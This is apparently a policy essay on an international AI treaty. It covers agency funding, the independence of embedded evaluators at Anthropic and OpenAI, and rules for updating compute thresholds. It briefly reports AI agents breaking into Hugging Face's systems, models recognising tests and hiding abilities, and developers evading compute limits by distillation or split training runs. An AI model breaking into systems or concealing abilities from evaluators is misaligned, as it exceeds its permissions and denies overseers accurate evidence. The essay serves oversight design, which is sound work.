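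The September draft on If Anyone Builds It would fund the AI agency's regular budget through assessed contributions, based on the UN scale with a floor and a ceiling. Members could also give voluntary money for AI safety research and for helping other countries. This division is sensible because a government couldn't stop inspections by cutting its voluntary contributions. But the UN scale for 2025 to 2027 assigns 22 per cent to the United States and about 20 per cent to China. Unless the ceiling changed these shares, the two countries the agency would mainly regulate would supply more than two-fifths of its regular budget. A reserve worth a year's spending would give the agency time if either stopped paying.

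Rules on who employs the staff matter as much as the budget. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute bars staff from taking instructions from governments and from revealing industrial secrets they learn at work. It also forbids governments to try to influence the staff.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons programmes from 1991, shows the risk of relying heavily on specialists whom governments lend and continue to pay. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The reports made Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies more credible. When the Security Council created UNSCOM's replacement that December, it made the inspectors UN employees.

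That change made the inspectors more credible, but it also made it harder to recruit people with direct experience of weapons programmes. Governments had lent such people to UNSCOM, and an international body can't easily hire enough of them itself. The IAEA still uses "cost-free experts" whom governments pay. An AI agency would be tempted to do the same, because it could hardly match what leading AI companies pay their engineers. The American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's November draft would check each other, but neither group would be independent of its government.

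### Experts and evidence inside AI companies

A climate panel can work mostly from published research by university scientists, but companies privately hold much of the best evidence on advanced AI, and the people who know how to train the largest models mostly work for a few developers. Even the field's leading academic conference, NeurIPS, depends heavily on industry money, as Bommasani acknowledges. A technical body that excluded everyone with ties to these companies would lose a great deal of knowledge, but rival governments would have good reason to distrust one that excluded nobody.

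Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, have let outside researchers work on their premises as embedded assessors, with access to internal systems that earlier outside testers didn't have. No law requires this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that AI executives signed that month, commits companies to independent evaluation but doesn't describe how it should work.

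An earlier investigation showed how much outside reviewers depend on the company they are examining. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

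METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Such a worry could influence the report without any threat from OpenAI. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because their access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

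The arrangements announced in October and November differ a good deal from one another:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
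| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside assessors. METR is in the top tier and can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Assessors in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. As recently as early October, people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what assessors published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI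 denied seeking approval over whole reports.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on requests for more material. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The assessors can therefore appeal beyond the managers they are assessing, although the committee still belongs to the same organisation.

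Apollo faces an extra restriction. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

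OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Its position is harder to accept because it had fired three safety researchers shortly before. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI maintains that the three broke rules on sensitive information and that safety concerns played no part. Whatever the reason for the firings, an employee who saw them may hesitate to tell an assessor something unwelcome.

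Evaluators who rely on a company for access can still produce findings that the company didn't publish itself. In November 2026 METR reported on about 11 weeks of internal Anthropic data and interviews with staff, in work separate from the new embedded programme. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up.

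McCandlish's second reason would also apply to an AI treaty, because a government may want to keep evidence that a compute threshold is out of date secret from its rivals. A technical body would have to examine that evidence in confidence and then ask governments to trust a conclusion they couldn't check. Governments would be more willing to trust it if the body included experts from rival countries who had all seen the same evidence.

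### Who checks the assessors, and who pays them

Assessors also have conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a small community whose members move between AI companies, evaluation groups and the charities that fund both safety research and evaluators. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard that a group of these evaluators wrote for themselves. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The IPCC's policy would catch some of this because it counts a pending application as a current interest, but it would also miss many past jobs.

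Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which excludes few people who are willing to sell their shares. A ban on anyone who had worked for a developer in the past five years would exclude many of those who know how a large training run works. Companies have their own reason to restrict movement, since they fear that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. One measure they have discussed would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but keep assessors from comparing companies, which an international technical body would need to do.

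Payment is the other weak point in evaluators' independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic, however, will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

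A field experiment in India supports that view. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers changed the rules for two years:

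- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the study can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, and repeating an AI assessment might require a second team with the same access to secret information. But a treaty body could adopt the first two changes fairly easily by collecting a levy from every developer above a compute threshold and choosing the assessors itself.

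## Choosing an update rule for AI thresholds

Even independent experts can't keep a compute threshold up to date if governments are slow to act on their advice or if a single government can block it. The table compares the rules for changing a technical parameter in the main treaty regimes, the EU and MIRI's two drafts.

| Parameter | Who proposes | To pass | To block | Without agreement | Time to legal effect | Use so far |
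|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate treaties: warming potentials | Governments | Consensus | One state | Old value stays | About 11 years for the latest methane value | Three sets adopted |
| Montreal Protocol: adjustments | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority of both developing and other countries | Over a third of votes cast, or half of either group | Existing schedule continues | Six months' notice, then six months | Fourteen, all by consensus |
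| ICAO: standards | States, Council or experts | 27 of 40 Council members | 14 Council members, or later 97 states; any state can opt out | Old standard stays | About two years to adopt, then weeks to years | Routine |
| Chemical weapons: schedules | Any member state | No objection, or two-thirds of the Conference | Over a third of the Conference | Old list stays | 360 days if nobody objects | First additions in 2019 |
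| IAEA: Additional Protocol lists | Board, with government experts | Board majority, in practice consensus | In practice one state | Old lists stay | Four months after adoption | Never |
| New START: technical protocol | Either side | Both sides | One side | Old text stays | No fixed wait | Eight agreements, 2012–2017 |
| EU AI Act: compute threshold | Commission | No vote needed | 361 members of Parliament, or 20 of 27 governments | New figure takes effect | Usually three to six months | Not yet |
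| MIRI draft, September 2025 | Technical body | Majority of a 15-member Council | Half of votes cast | Old limit stays | Immediate in an emergency | Draft only |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Technical body | Both Council members | One member | Old limit stays | Immediate in an emergency, for 30 days | Draft only |

The IAEA's lists show that an update rule can go unused even when the vote it requires is easy to win. For AI, what happens when states fail to agree may matter more than how many votes a change needs, because under most of these rules the old value stays in force.

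### What a delay costs

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a threshold that governments leave unchanged for *d* years permits training that would have required *g*<sup>*d*</sup> times as much compute at the start. With *g* = 3, a developer limited to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP can, after one year, train a model that would have required 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the treaty began.

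The newest estimate of *g* is about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four measurements and comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development. The main measurement uses the same method as *The Price of Progress* (2025), which takes the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed test score and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. This leaves a threefold yearly drop in the computation needed. That figure is for inference (running a finished model), whereas a treaty would limit training.

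Estimates for training are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, using research from 2024, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20 over the following year.

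MIRI picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, and measures how fast that minimum falls. This is close to what treaty designers need to know, because a later developer might reach a dangerous ability with little computation. But developers often keep their training computation secret, so each trend is based on only a few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar direct comparison, got estimates from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and warns that the method is quite unreliable.

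The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the limit itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold (2.7-fold a year), but for runs of about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP it may have been only 20-fold (1.35-fold a year). The measured progress happened while training runs were growing quickly, so progress under a fixed limit could be slower. However, MIRI's limits are far above 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

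Progress could also accelerate. In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research keeps speeding up as AI does more of it, without more chips or people. Tadepalli doesn't treat that share as a probability, but if research did speed up this way, *g* would rise over time and the figures below would be too low for long delays.

| Delay | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
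| 30 days (MIRI's emergency power) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four months (IAEA lists, after adoption) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Six months (ozone adjustments, after adoption) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 600 days (the Novichok change) | 4.5 | 6 | 44 | 140 |
| 56 months (aircraft tracking after MH370) | 72 | 170 | 46,000 | 1.2 million |

At *g* = 3, a limit fixed at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would, after 600 days, permit the equivalent of twice DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The largest numbers in the bottom row merely extrapolate rates that nobody should expect to last almost five years, but even the lowest estimate in that row gives a factor of 72.

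Updating a limit would often take longer than the legal delay, because someone first has to notice that the limit is out of date and persuade others. The ozone treaty's six-month delay also follows six months' notice, so the wait is at least a year.

Governments could also decide how much slippage they will accept and calculate the longest delay that keeps within it. For slippage of a factor of two, that delay is log 2 ÷ log *g* years, or about nine months at *g* = 2.5, seven and a half at 3, three and a half at 10, and less than three at 20. The EU's minimum of three months would be fast enough for all of these except *g* = 20, provided the Commission acted as soon as the limit began to slip.

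A schedule of automatic cuts would relieve much of this pressure. If the limit falls by a factor of *k* each year without a vote, a delay of *d* years leaves it too high by a factor of (*g*/*k*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If drafters choose *k* = 3 and the true rate *g* turns out to be 10, a 600-day delay leaves the limit too high by a factor of 7 instead of 44. If the true rate is 2.5, the limit ends up about a quarter lower than intended, which is a small error by comparison. The schedule would need a floor, because cuts of this size would bring a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP down to MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four years.

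### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that training computation determines what a model can do, but developers can add abilities in several other ways. One is to let a finished model compute for longer over each answer, which doesn't count towards a training threshold. Barnett sees some protection in the possibility that dangerous amounts of inference would need a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching. That protection is shrinking as AI gets cheaper to run. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

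Developers can also reduce training computation through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. MIRI's draft counts the operations that adjust a model's parameters, which seems to leave out the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs, while the EU includes it. Neither MIRI's draft nor the EU would count the computation used to train the teacher towards the new model's total.

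Developers could also spread one training run across many clusters, each too small to require registration. Lowering the Strict Threshold wouldn't stop this, because inspectors wouldn't see the run. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic such a run would create. A completely new approach to AI might need so little computation that no practical threshold would catch it.

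### FLOP and plutonium as measures

FLOP and kilograms of plutonium are both proxies for danger that inspectors can count. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on the designer's skill, much as the computation needed for a capable model depends on the developer's skill. But the long dispute over the IAEA's 8 kg figure is mostly about whether to lower it to 4 kg or somewhat less, while at *g* = 3 a compute threshold drifts by a factor of two in under eight months.

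An inspector who doubts a plutonium measurement can also weigh the material again, and 8 kg that disappeared last year still exists somewhere. The computing operations used to train a model leave only the model and some records, so an inspector who doubts a log has to look for other evidence or repeat part of the training.

Japan's Rokkasho plant would take about nine hours to separate 8 kg of plutonium at its design capacity, while the largest known AI data centre could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 11 minutes. The second estimate combines the data centre's capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with Scher and colleagues' figures for chip speed. No real training run would use so many chips so efficiently. Still, inspectors who visit once a month could miss a great deal, so they would need equipment that monitors the chips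 continuously.

### Testing models instead of counting FLOP

Governments care about what a model can do, so a limit on abilities would be more direct than a limit on computation, and nobody would have to estimate *g* to keep it current. The treaty would cover a small model that could help someone design a pathogen, however little computation was used to train it.

A model can't be tested before it exists, so by the time testers find a dangerous ability, the developer already has the model. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the best open models take up about a terabyte, small enough to copy easily. A government that deleted such a model might never be able to prove to a rival that no copy remained.

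Test results can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks so that it looks more capable than it is in ordinary use. Under a treaty, they would often have an incentive to make it look harmless instead. Models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem the UN's scientific panel raised in July 2026, could make the results even more misleading.

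A test result showing no dangerous abilities also goes out of date, because better prompts or further training can add abilities later. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that someone could make dangerous by modifying them, and testing the current version can't rule that out.

A test result that shows a dangerous ability is usually more informative than one that shows none, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one in a realistic task. Tests are therefore better grounds for lowering a compute threshold than for raising it. They can't easily replace the threshold for deciding, before training starts, who may go ahead.

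### If a permitted model proves dangerous

Suppose models trained with about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is within MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, turn out to be able to do much of the work of designing more capable successors. The technical body wants to cut the limit to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, but one of the two leading AI powers objects because its companies are about to train many more such models.

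If the council had two members and required consensus, an emergency cut would lapse after thirty days. The two powers would then have no common rule and would argue over individual training runs.

In the 15-member Council of the September draft on If Anyone Builds It, if four members side with the objector, the cut survives by ten votes to five and stays in force throughout. This is the best outcome on paper, but it depends on the cooperation of the losing power, which has many of the relevant data centres on its territory. If that government closed them to inspectors, the limit would still be valid, but the other members couldn't check compliance there.

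A double majority like the ozone treaty's makes the result depend on how the states with data centres vote. Suppose an AI treaty has 100 parties, all vote, and ten have large AI data centres. The cut needs 67 votes, including at least six from those ten and 46 from the other 90. If 80 of the 90 vote for it, six votes from the ten are enough to bind everyone. With only five, the cut fails even though 85 states support it. If drafters also copied the ozone treaty's timetable, the cut would take effect after a year, eleven months after a thirty-day emergency measure had run out.

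An opt-out rule would probably make the cut easiest to adopt but do the least good. The objecting power would declare a difference, and its companies would carry on as before. Its rival would then have to fall behind or declare a difference too.

### If the limit proves too strict

Suppose that the limit has fallen to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and several years of tests have shown no sign of danger in models up to 10<sup>24</sup>. Researchers want larger models for work that the medical and safety exemptions don't cover. The technical body proposes returning to the old limit. Companies would push hard for this, since they increased the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year from 2020 until the treaty.

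In a council of two, either government can refuse an update for reasons unrelated to safety. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China may welcome a limit that stops the United States from pulling further ahead, and the United States may welcome one that makes it harder for China to catch up. Researchers would then lose useful models for no good reason.

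A simple majority in the 15-member Council could raise the limit. If the tests had missed something, the Council could later vote to restore the old limit, but it couldn't recall the models companies had trained in the meantime.

The double majority is more useful for raising the limit than for the emergency cut. States with large data centres would probably support a higher limit because their companies would gain. The other states would gain less and share the danger, so requiring their separate majority provides a check. For the cut, separate consent had to come from the group with the most money to lose.

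An opt-out would let cautious governments keep the lower limit at home, but their companies would fall behind, and their citizens would still face the risks from models trained in other countries.

### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

A limit that is too loose for even a few months can allow permanent damage, while one that is too strict mostly delays benefits. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the development or release of a dangerous model. Barnett helped write MIRI's draft and so has a view to defend, but a copied file is hard to recall whether or not that view is right.

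This difference is the main argument for an asymmetric rule, which requires fewer votes to lower a limit than to raise it. In a council of *n* members, let *t* be the votes needed to tighten a limit and *l* the votes needed to loosen it. If every member votes and prefers one of two values, the council always reaches a stable decision when:

*t* + *l* = *n* + 1

The votes needed to tighten a limit and the votes needed to loosen it can be set to add up to one more than the number of council members. With a larger sum, some disagreements leave the existing limit in place whatever it is, and with a smaller one, two camps could keep reversing each other. A council of 15 could require five votes to tighten and eleven to loosen. A council of two could let either member lower the limit but require both to raise it. MIRI's November draft requires both members to agree to either change, so its sum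 is four instead of three.

Under the asymmetric version, the cut to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would stand in either council. Raising the limit again would take eleven votes, or the agreement of both powers, so a few governments could keep a limit that no longer served any purpose.

That makes overreach more likely. Five governments could lower the limit repeatedly, and eleven would have to agree each time to restore it. In a council of two, one government could use a cut to hurt the other's companies, and would lose little if its own companies were behind. Scher and colleagues worry about a similar danger, that overzealous people could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit, so they want a careful review process.

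Governments would foresee this before signing. Finke expects them to prefer agreements that leave them a way out if their view of AI's risks and benefits changes, and thinks a treaty that gives them too little control is more likely to be broken. Even an excellent voting rule would be useless if it kept the United States or China from joining the treaty.

Expiry dates would answer part of this objection. Five votes could lower the limit for six months, after which a majority would have to confirm the cut. Other governments would have time to run their own tests, and a small group couldn't impose a permanent rule as long as the treaty required new evidence before the same group could repeat the cut. In a council of two, however, confirmation would need both members, so an expiry date would only postpone the deadlock from thirty days to six months.

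Regular reviews would help governments that want to loosen a limit. The treaty could require the technical body to report every six months on whether each limit is still justified, which would avoid the IAEA's difficulty in getting a first review started.

The treaty could also set bounds on what the council may change. It might allow any Strict Threshold between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require a full amendment for anything outside that range. Each government would then know when it signed the strictest limit it could face. The bounds would also have to cover definitions, because a new way of counting operations could double the real limit without changing the stated number. The September draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a Council majority change definitions as well as thresholds.

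However, algorithmic progress would use up a tenfold range in about two years at *g* = 3 and in one year at *g* = 10. MIRI's November draft sets the first review conference after three years, when *g* = 3 would have produced a 27-fold gain. Drafters would therefore need a wider range, or one that moves down on a schedule along with the limit.

An asymmetric rule with bounds and an expiry date would be a smaller concession for the United States and China than it first appears. Under MIRI's November draft, American or Chinese inspectors can already refuse any declared run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Letting either government lower the Monitored Threshold for six months would extend this veto to smaller runs, which the draft leaves uninspected.
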